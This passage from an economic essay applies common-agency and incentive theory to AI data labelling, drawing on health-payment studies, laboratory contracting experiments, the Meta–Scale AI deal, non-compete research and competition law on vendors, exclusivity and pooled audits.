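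*Association of Mandatory Bundled Payments for Joint Replacement* (2019) looks at patients in Medicare Advantage, whose private plans were outside the programme. They too used nursing homes and other institutions less after surgery, though the drop was generally smaller than for Medicare's own patients. The effect was larger in hospitals with few Medicare Advantage patients, perhaps because these hospitals had more money at stake in the new payments. If labelling works similarly, a developer that provides most of someone's income will have the most influence on how that person works for others.

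Incentives can also harm patients they do not cover. *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives* (Britteon, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) studied a regional payment reform in the English National Health Service that rewarded care for certain groups of patients. Among emergency patients outside those groups whose physicians had no exposure to the incentives, mortality rose by 0.32 percentage points (standard error 0.11) compared with other regions. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but something else may have changed in the region at the same time.

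Unlike the worker in the multitask model, these physicians did not divide their own attention between rewarded and unrewarded patients. The harm may instead have come through resources they shared with colleagues, such as nurses or beds. A labelling vendor could cause similar harm by moving its best reviewers to the project with the largest bonus, even if no labeller worked on both projects. The English case involves one health service and two groups of patients, so it is evidence more about shared resources than about competing payers.

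### Doctors' habits and labellers' instructions

A hospital that redesigns how it cares for patients after knee surgery will probably use the new routine whoever is paying, because running two routines on the same ward would be awkward. But each labelling project has its own guidelines, time limits and reviewers. A labeller who moves between projects is supposed to change standards, and a reviewer may mark down anyone who doesn't.

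Workers' habits, such as checking citations or relying on a chatbot, should carry over from one buyer to the next, but a preference for detailed answers may not suit the next buyer. One buyer's incentives will therefore probably help another buyer less in labelling than in medicine, and how much they help will depend on how similar the buyers' instructions are.

Time is another obstacle. The Massachusetts saving became clear only in the second year of a contract with established organisations, whereas some labelling projects end within weeks. Vendors are more like hospitals, because they last longer than any one project and can use the same screening tests, training material and reviewers for several clients. We may therefore learn more from the US health studies about developers that share a vendor than about developers that share a labeller.

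### Two buyers and one worker in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can add a second principal and hold everything else constant, which they cannot easily do with a hospital and its insurers. Alevy (2006), in *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics*, had students at the University of Maryland play a contracting game for real money. There were 23 pairs, each with one principal and one agent, and 25 groups of three, in which two principals shared an agent. Each pair or group stayed together for eight rounds.

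The agent had two tasks and chose an effort e from 1 to 6 on each, at a cost of e²/2 points. Each unit of effort was worth 6 points to a principal. A lone principal gained from both tasks, while in the groups of three each principal gained from only one. Principals offered a fixed fee and an incentive rate for each task, which could be negative. The agent could accept or refuse the combined offer, and everyone saw the resulting effort.

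A lone principal who expects the agent to maximise earnings should set a rate of 6 on each task, or 12 in total, and recover the money through a negative fee. If two principals settle their incentive rates before their fees, each should offer 4 on its own task and −2 on the other's, so the agent faces a combined rate of 2 on each task, or 4 in total. If they choose rates and fees at the same time, the full rate of 6 on each task can also be an equilibrium. This agrees with Bernheim and Whinston's result that separate contracts need not cause any loss when there is no risk to share.

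| | One principal | Two principals |
|---|---|---|
| Average total incentive rate offered | 5.95 | 2.45 |
| Offers the agent accepted | 91% | 77% |
| Share of possible surplus, accepted offers | 81% | 65% |
| Share of possible surplus, all offers | 74% | 50% |

The last row counts a refused offer as zero. Two principals offered much weaker incentives than one, and their groups achieved half the possible surplus. Agents refused two principals more often because the combined offers were worse. They were no more likely to refuse a given offer when it came from two people.

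The low-rate prediction requires principals to reward their own task and penalise the other's, but only 29 percent of offers in the groups of three did this. When both principals made such offers, the average total rate fell to 0.33 and agents accepted 57 percent of the contracts, compared with 3.30 and 83 percent when neither did.

With experience, lone principals raised their total rate by about 0.36 a round, while the rates offered by two principals showed no trend. Agents partly made up for the weak incentives by working harder than their own earnings justified, apparently in return for generous fixed fees. Without this extra effort, accepted contracts would have produced 74 percent of the possible surplus with one principal and 59 percent with two. In the final round, agents with two principals became less generous, while the change for agents with one principal was not statistically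 significant. If labellers behave the same way, they may be least willing to put in extra effort when a project is about to end.

The experiment tests competition between contracts without moral hazard, because the principals could see the agent's effort. Each principal could also penalise the agent for working for the other, and the agent had to accept both offers or neither. Both conditions are unusual in labelling. More generally, two people who could have reached an efficient outcome mostly failed to, even though they kept the same partner for eight rounds and had full information about what had happened.

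### Which equilibrium people reach

In other experiments, several principals bid to influence one decision. Suppose a vendor must choose one set of guidelines for a dataset that two developers will share, and each option is worth the following amounts to the developers.

| Guidelines | Legal developer | Medical developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal focus | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Compromise | $8,000 | $8,000 | $16,000 |
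| Medical focus | $0 | $9,000 | $9,000 |

The compromise is worth the most in total, and the developers can secure it for only $3,000 between them. The legal developer offers $3,000 for a legal focus and $1,000 for the compromise. The medical developer offers $3,000 for a medical focus and $2,000 for the compromise. The vendor earns $3,000 whatever it chooses, so it is willing to choose the compromise. Bernheim and Whinston call this a truthful equilibrium because the differences between each developer's offers match the differences in what the options are worth to it.

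But if each developer bids only for its favourite and both offer $9,000, the vendor can choose the legal focus. The legal developer then gains $1,000 and the medical developer gains nothing. Neither can secure the compromise alone without losing money, because it would have to pay $9,000 for something worth $8,000 to it. Kirchsteiger and Prat (1999), in *Common Agency and Computational Complexity*, call this a natural equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each principal offers money for at most one option, which takes far less calculation than working out a full set of truthful offers.

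*Inefficient equilibria in lobbying* (Kirchsteiger and Prat, 2001) applies the distinction between natural and truthful equilibria to interest groups. It reports an experiment on a game in which the two kinds of equilibrium lead to different choices. The option predicted by the natural equilibrium won in 65 percent of matches, and the one predicted by the truthful equilibrium won in less than 5 percent. These results are a reason to be cautious about models that assume buyers will find the equilibrium that suits them best. Developers with legal and economic advice may calculate better than experimental subjects, but they also face more options and know less about each other.

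People reach efficient outcomes in some games of this type. Ensthaler, Huck and Leutgeb (2020), in *Games played through agents in the laboratory*, tested a model by Prat and Rustichini in which several principals make offers to several agents. The model predicts an efficient outcome whenever the principals do not randomise their offers. In the experiment, it predicted the agents' actions very well, but the principals' offers differed systematically from the equilibrium offers. In the 2016 version of the study, most offers led to efficient outcomes, even though some were lower than predicted.

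They explain the differences with quantal response equilibrium, a theory in which people make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones, and expect others to do the same. On this account, developers could pay amounts other than those predicted by a model that assumes no mistakes, and still get the work it predicts. Galiani, Long and colleagues (2016), in *Horizontal and Vertical Conflict*, also found support for common-agency models in a laboratory version of political conflict, where constituencies want different policies and those in government can enrich themselves.

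In the experiments by Kirchsteiger and Prat and by Ensthaler and colleagues, computers played the agents. The results therefore show how buyers bid against each other, but not how fatigue, habits and a sense of fairness affect a labeller's response to the bids.

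## Vendors, exclusivity and joint action by buyers

Developers could keep their contracts from interfering with each other by paying through one vendor, by barring labellers from working for rivals, or by acting together. In theory, a single vendor restores the joint optimum, but only if no developer can also pay the labellers directly. Exclusive contracts end the competition for a labeller's hours, but often leave the labeller worse off. Pooled audits may achieve more than a joint bonus would, and they avoid an agreement on pay, which competition law generally forbids.

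### One vendor in the middle

Bernheim and Whinston show that a risk-neutral intermediary can end the free-riding in their general model. If a labelling vendor is the intermediary, each developer offers it a payment for each possible outcome, and only the vendor contracts with the labeller. Because the vendor is risk-neutral, the developers' separate contracts with it can reach the joint optimum.

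In the earlier example, two developers each value full care at $100 and pay the labeller separately on a shared measure. The labeller takes only two-thirds of full care, and the net gain is $88.89. If the developers pay a vendor instead, each offers its full $100 and recovers money through a lower fixed price. The vendor earns $200 for full care and does best by setting the labeller's rate at $100. The labeller then takes full care, and the net gain is $100, the same as at the joint optimum.

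Neither developer gains by cutting its rate to a risk-neutral vendor. In the general theory, developers trim their bonuses to reduce the risk premium they pay the labeller, but a risk-neutral vendor charges no premium for an uncertain income.

The same reasoning applies when developers want different tasks that compete for the labeller's effort. A vendor that receives the full value of both tasks would set the rates a joint buyer would choose (0.40 instead of 0.57 in the example with k = 0.5).

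A large vendor may be nearly indifferent to luck in checking, because chance errors across thousands of labellers mostly average out, though errors from unclear guidelines do not, since they affect everyone on a project. The remedy also requires developers to pay the vendor more for better work, because a flat price per label gives the vendor no direct reason to reward care.

### Where the remedy fails

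Bernheim and Whinston stress that the developers must not deal directly with the labeller. In the example, each developer pays the vendor exactly what care is worth to that developer, so the developer loses nothing if care falls. A developer that could also see the labeller's score could offer to take half of the labeller's bonus. The labeller's pay would drop by $75, but so would the labeller's cost of effort and risk. The developer would collect $25 on average, the vendor would lose $50, and care would fall by half.

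That scheme depends on access to the vendor's scores. More often, a developer that hires directly will want the same people for a separate project, which brings back the competition for their hours.

A similar problem arises when labellers have accounts at two vendors, because the vendors become the competing buyers. A vendor can balance its own clients' projects against each other, but it has no reason to hold back a bonus that draws labellers away from another vendor.

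Vendors also do work that their clients cannot see, such as screening applicants and checking labels. A risk-neutral vendor would do this work well if it received the full value of good work, but its fixed price would then be so low that it would lose money on bad batches. If vendors refuse such terms, Lefebvre and Martimort's result for workers who cannot be made to pay applies to vendors, and developers who set their bonuses separately again get worse work.

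### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Developers will share a vendor only if they trust it with their plans. In June 2025, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which also supplied Meta's rivals. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025), Google decided within days to move its main contracts elsewhere. Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, when Scale's revenue was $870 million, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Microsoft and xAI were also pulling back. Developers often give a vendor proprietary data and prototype products, and they feared that Meta would learn what they were working on.

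Meta's stake was only one reason for the departures. Google had been looking for other vendors for more than a year. OpenAI also stopped using Scale, but a spokesperson told Metz (2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*) that the company had begun to do so before the deal because it needed more specialised expertise.

A month after the deal, Scale laid off about 200 employees and 500 contractors, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, reported that by July 2026 Scale's business in AI applications for companies was on track to overtake its data business within 18 months. In December, Scale cut dozens more jobs from the team that works with leading AI developers. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs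 in Fresh Restructuring*, still lists OpenAI and Google among that team's clients, so their break with Scale may not have been complete.

Meta's shares in Scale AI carry no votes, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). But Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder, is Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer. His dual role may worry rivals more than the shares do.

None of these reports suggests that Scale's labellers became less careful. The case matters because work moved from one shared vendor to several. The chief executive of Handshake, a competitor, told Reuters that demand had tripled overnight. If labellers follow the work to several platforms, conflicts that one vendor could have managed will arise between vendors instead. But Reuters' sources said that the structure of labelling contracts would let Google leave quickly. A vendor that could lose a client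 that fast has a strong reason to keep the client satisfied, much as a labeller does under the threat of dismissal.

Vendors can turn away buyers too. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, a post on Scale's blog, Fenkell (2026) writes that the company does not sell data to Chinese labs and has lost revenue as a result. This policy does not stop a labeller from also working for a vendor that supplies those labs.

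### Labelling in-house

A developer can avoid sharing labellers by employing its own. Brendan Foody of Mercor told Reuters that many AI labs wanted to do this to keep their data secure. Mercor sells recruitment technology, so it would benefit from such hiring. Full-time employees have little time to work for a second buyer, so developers no longer compete for their hours. But employees can still leave for a rival, and the employer cannot see how careful they are.

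Meta's experience shows that workers can be unwilling even when they have only one employer. Stan (2026), in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, describes open revolt in a unit of 6,500 people after Meta drafted engineers to label data. People who resent a task may do it carelessly even if nobody else is bidding for their time.

### When an exclusive contract pays

Exclusivity lets a developer use outside labellers without sharing them. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Exclusive Dealing*, study two manufacturers who each offer a retailer one set of terms for carrying only their product and another for carrying both products. They find that the three parties end up with whichever arrangement gives them the largest total gain, after allowing for any waste that separate contracts cause. If separate contracts cause no waste, exclusivity clauses serve no purpose.

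In one version of their model, the retailer is risk-averse, its effort is hidden, and its pay depends linearly on each manufacturer's own sales. This is close to the multitask example with own-task pay. The next table applies their reasoning to that example, showing the total weekly gain to the labeller and both developers when full care is worth $100 to each developer.

| Cost link between tasks | Shared, joint contracts | Shared, separate contracts | One developer only | Expected arrangement |
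|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $25.00 | Shared |
| k = 0.2 | $37.90 | $37.30 | $25.00 | Shared |
| k = 0.5 | $26.70 | $21.80 | $25.00 | Exclusive |
| k = 0.6 | $24.00 | $15.80 | $25.00 | Exclusive |

Exclusivity is better than uncoordinated sharing when k is above about 0.44. At k = 0.5, sharing the labeller would still be worth more than exclusivity if the developers could coordinate. Exclusive contracts therefore make most sense for projects that draw on the same limited attention, and little sense for unrelated ones.

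Exclusivity can also benefit the labeller. When two equally placed developers bid for an exclusive contract, each is willing to give up the whole $25 to win, so the labeller receives all of it. If the labeller instead works for both and k = 0.2, each developer keeps about $12.30 and the labeller gets about $12.70.

A ban on exclusivity can hurt the people it is meant to protect. If the manufacturers' products are perfect substitutes, Bernheim and Whinston find that a ban lowers retail prices but leaves the retailer to bear the loss from worse incentives. If demand for each product is unrelated to demand for the other, the retailer would carry both even without a ban. But under a ban there is no equilibrium unless the manufacturers randomise their offers, so the option to demand exclusivity can help the parties settle on contracts even if nobody uses it.

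### Exclusivity that keeps a rival out

Exclusive contracts can also be profitable because they harm people outside the deal. Bernheim and Whinston show this with a model in which two retail markets develop one after the other and a manufacturer must serve both to cover the cost of an investment.

For example, suppose two developers want labels from doctors now and from nurses next year. Each group's work is worth $100,000 in total if both developers use it, $90,000 if only the first does and $80,000 if only the second does. The second developer must spend $15,000 on software before it can use any labels. Its use of the labels adds $10,000 of value for each group, so the software is worth buying if the developer can hire both groups.

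If the first developer signs the doctors exclusively, the second can gain only $10,000 from the nurses, so it does not buy the software. With two developers bidding, the nurses would have earned $70,000 more than their alternative, but the first developer is then the only buyer and does not have to pay them anything above that alternative. The total gain to everyone falls by only $5,000. The first developer can pay the doctors for exclusivity with part of what it saves on the nurses.

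A ban on exclusivity clauses might not prevent this. In the model, the first manufacturer may respond by selling the retailer so much that it has no room for the rival's product. High minimum weekly hours could similarly leave labellers no time to work for a rival developer, even without an exclusivity clause.

### What non-competes do to freelancers

There is little public evidence on how often labellers sign such terms. RBUS's *Read Before You Sign*, an anonymous guide for AI contractors, describes non-compete clauses and clauses that forbid approaching a company's clients or workers for two years or more. It does not name the companies that use them, so it is weak evidence of how common the clauses are.

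*Clause and Effect* (Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, 2026) gives a better idea of what the clauses do. It reports an experiment in which a finance company made freelance recruiters about 14,000 offers of short contracts, starting with up to an hour of screening job applications. The researchers randomly varied the pay and whether the contract had a non-compete clause. Every contract had a non-disclosure agreement. A competing company later offered the recruiters work.

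Removing the non-compete increased moves to the competitor by 36 to 52 percent and raised total earnings from the two companies by 12 to 17 percent. The researchers found no increase in leaks of confidential material. This suggests developers worried about secrets could rely on non-disclosure agreements alone, although information about an unreleased AI model may be more tempting to leak than a list of job candidates.

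Unlike the retailer in Bernheim and Whinston's model, the recruiters did not bargain over the clause. When it was on page seven, half of those who opened the contract spent 2.6 seconds or less on that page. Making the clause prominent left recruiters 15 percent less likely to accept the job, about the same effect as cutting pay by $12 an hour. Workers who signed a non-compete were not paid more for it. The labeller's $25 in the example above is therefore a poor guide to what labellers would receive for a clause they had not noticed.

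The experiment's main results don't cover the quality of work, so the benefit to the buyer remains theoretical. That benefit also depends on when the exclusivity clause applies. A clause that applies only during a project stops a rival from bidding for the labeller's hours, but it doesn't strengthen the threat of dismissal, because a dismissed labeller can go straight to the rival. A clause that continues after the project does strengthen that threat, but it also hurts careful labellers whose projects end early. Since many labellers spend unpaid hours waiting for tasks, exclusivity without guaranteed work would cost them income even while they kept their jobs.

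Cowgill and colleagues note that about a dozen US states had banned non-competes for some or all workers by 2024, while a federal ban was struck down. These limits may not help workers who don't know about them. In the experiment, the clauses reduced job moves even in states that do not enforce them, after the company reminded departing workers of their obligations.

### Agreements between developers

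Developers who want to keep sharing labellers could instead agree on the joint bonus, but competition law is the main obstacle. Bernheim and Whinston noted in 1986 that the law forbids open cooperation between companies in the same industry that share an agent. In 2016 guidance, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission warned employers not to agree on pay or promise not to hire each other's workers. Unless such agreements are a necessary part of a wider legitimate collaboration, they are illegal, even when made through a third party, and can lead to criminal charges. In January 2025, the agencies kept this position in new guidelines and warned that exchanging information about pay can also be illegal.

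Developers can therefore buy from the same vendor but cannot use it to agree on labellers' pay. The rule protects labellers' fixed fees. In the dismissal example, a labeller could earn $780 a week from a rival buyer. If the two buyers agreed on pay and the best job outside labelling paid $600 a week, they could cut the labeller's weekly pay by up to $180.

Even if developers could legally compensate each other for bonuses, it would not help. Bernheim and Whinston show that such payments do not affect the outcome if the developers can still deal with the labeller, because the payments change which developer gains from good work but not the total gain.

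The payments would have to come from a risk-neutral outsider who has no dealings with the labeller. In the two-developer example, each developer would pay the labeller a rate of $50. In return for a fixed charge, the outsider would pay each developer the $100 that its rival gains from full care, minus the $50 that the rival pays the labeller for it. Each developer would then face the gains and costs of both, so it would choose the joint optimum on its own. But the outsider would need to know what the data was worth to each developer, and rivals are unlikely to reveal that.

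### Common tests and pooled audits

Developers can improve labellers' incentives without agreeing on pay if they share the work of measuring quality. A common entry test would spare labellers from taking a new unpaid test for every project, but it measures skill on the day, not how careful someone will be later. It could also weaken the threat of dismissal by making it easier to find the next project. In the earlier example, where a new project takes five weeks to find, cutting corners costs a labeller $40 on average. If a certificate for passing the test reduced the search to one week, that cost would fall to about $10, unless dismissal for careless work also cancelled the certificate.

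Pooled audits are more promising. Suppose two developers who buy the same labels pay an auditor to check more of them, which halves the variance of the noise in their shared measure. Under the formula from the general theory, each developer would then raise its rate from $33.33 to $50, and the labeller would work at full care. Before the cost of the audit, the net gain would rise from $88.89 to $125, which is more than the $100 the developers could achieve by agreeing on pay and keeping the old measure.

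The developers would still have to share the cost. Each gains about $18 a week per labeller from the audit, so neither would pay the full $25, but both would benefit from splitting it.

Better measurement also helps developers with separate projects, although they still compete for the same workers' hours. In the multitask example with k = 0.5, halving the noise in each developer's measure reduces the loss caused by separate contracts from 18 percent of joint surplus to 7 percent. Confidentiality may stop developers from auditing those projects together, but they could still pay one auditor to inspect a shared vendor's screening and spot checks, which would make the vendor's effort easier to see. More frequent checks would also strengthen the threat of dismissal.

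### Shared worker records

A record shared between platforms would strengthen the threat of dismissal, as in the earlier example, but its effect on bonuses depends on what it contains. If it included current scores from rivals' projects, developers could impose the penalties described in the multitask models. Sharing only summary results after a project ends would prevent most of these penalties.

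The main fairness objection is that vendors make mistakes. Suppose one labeller in ten is careless, and a vendor's check flags 80 percent of careless labellers and 5 percent of careful ones. Out of 1,000 labellers, it flags 80 careless ones and 45 careful ones, so more than a third of those with a bad record do not deserve it. If a bad record required flags from two vendors, only about two careful labellers would have one, along with 64 careless ones. This works only if the vendors' mistakes are independent. Two vendors whose reviewers misjudge the same dialect would flag the same careful people.

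A shared record would also raise privacy concerns, because companies a labeller has never worked for could see how former clients rated them, and perhaps which developers those clients were. Labellers' consent would mean little if they had to give it to get work. European Union data-protection law gives people the right to see personal data about them and have errors corrected, but a labeller may struggle to challenge a score when the task behind it is confidential. A fair system would at least need to give reasons, allow appeals and delete old entries. Each developer would also have to make its own hiring decisions, because an agreement to reject everyone with a bad record could break competition law.
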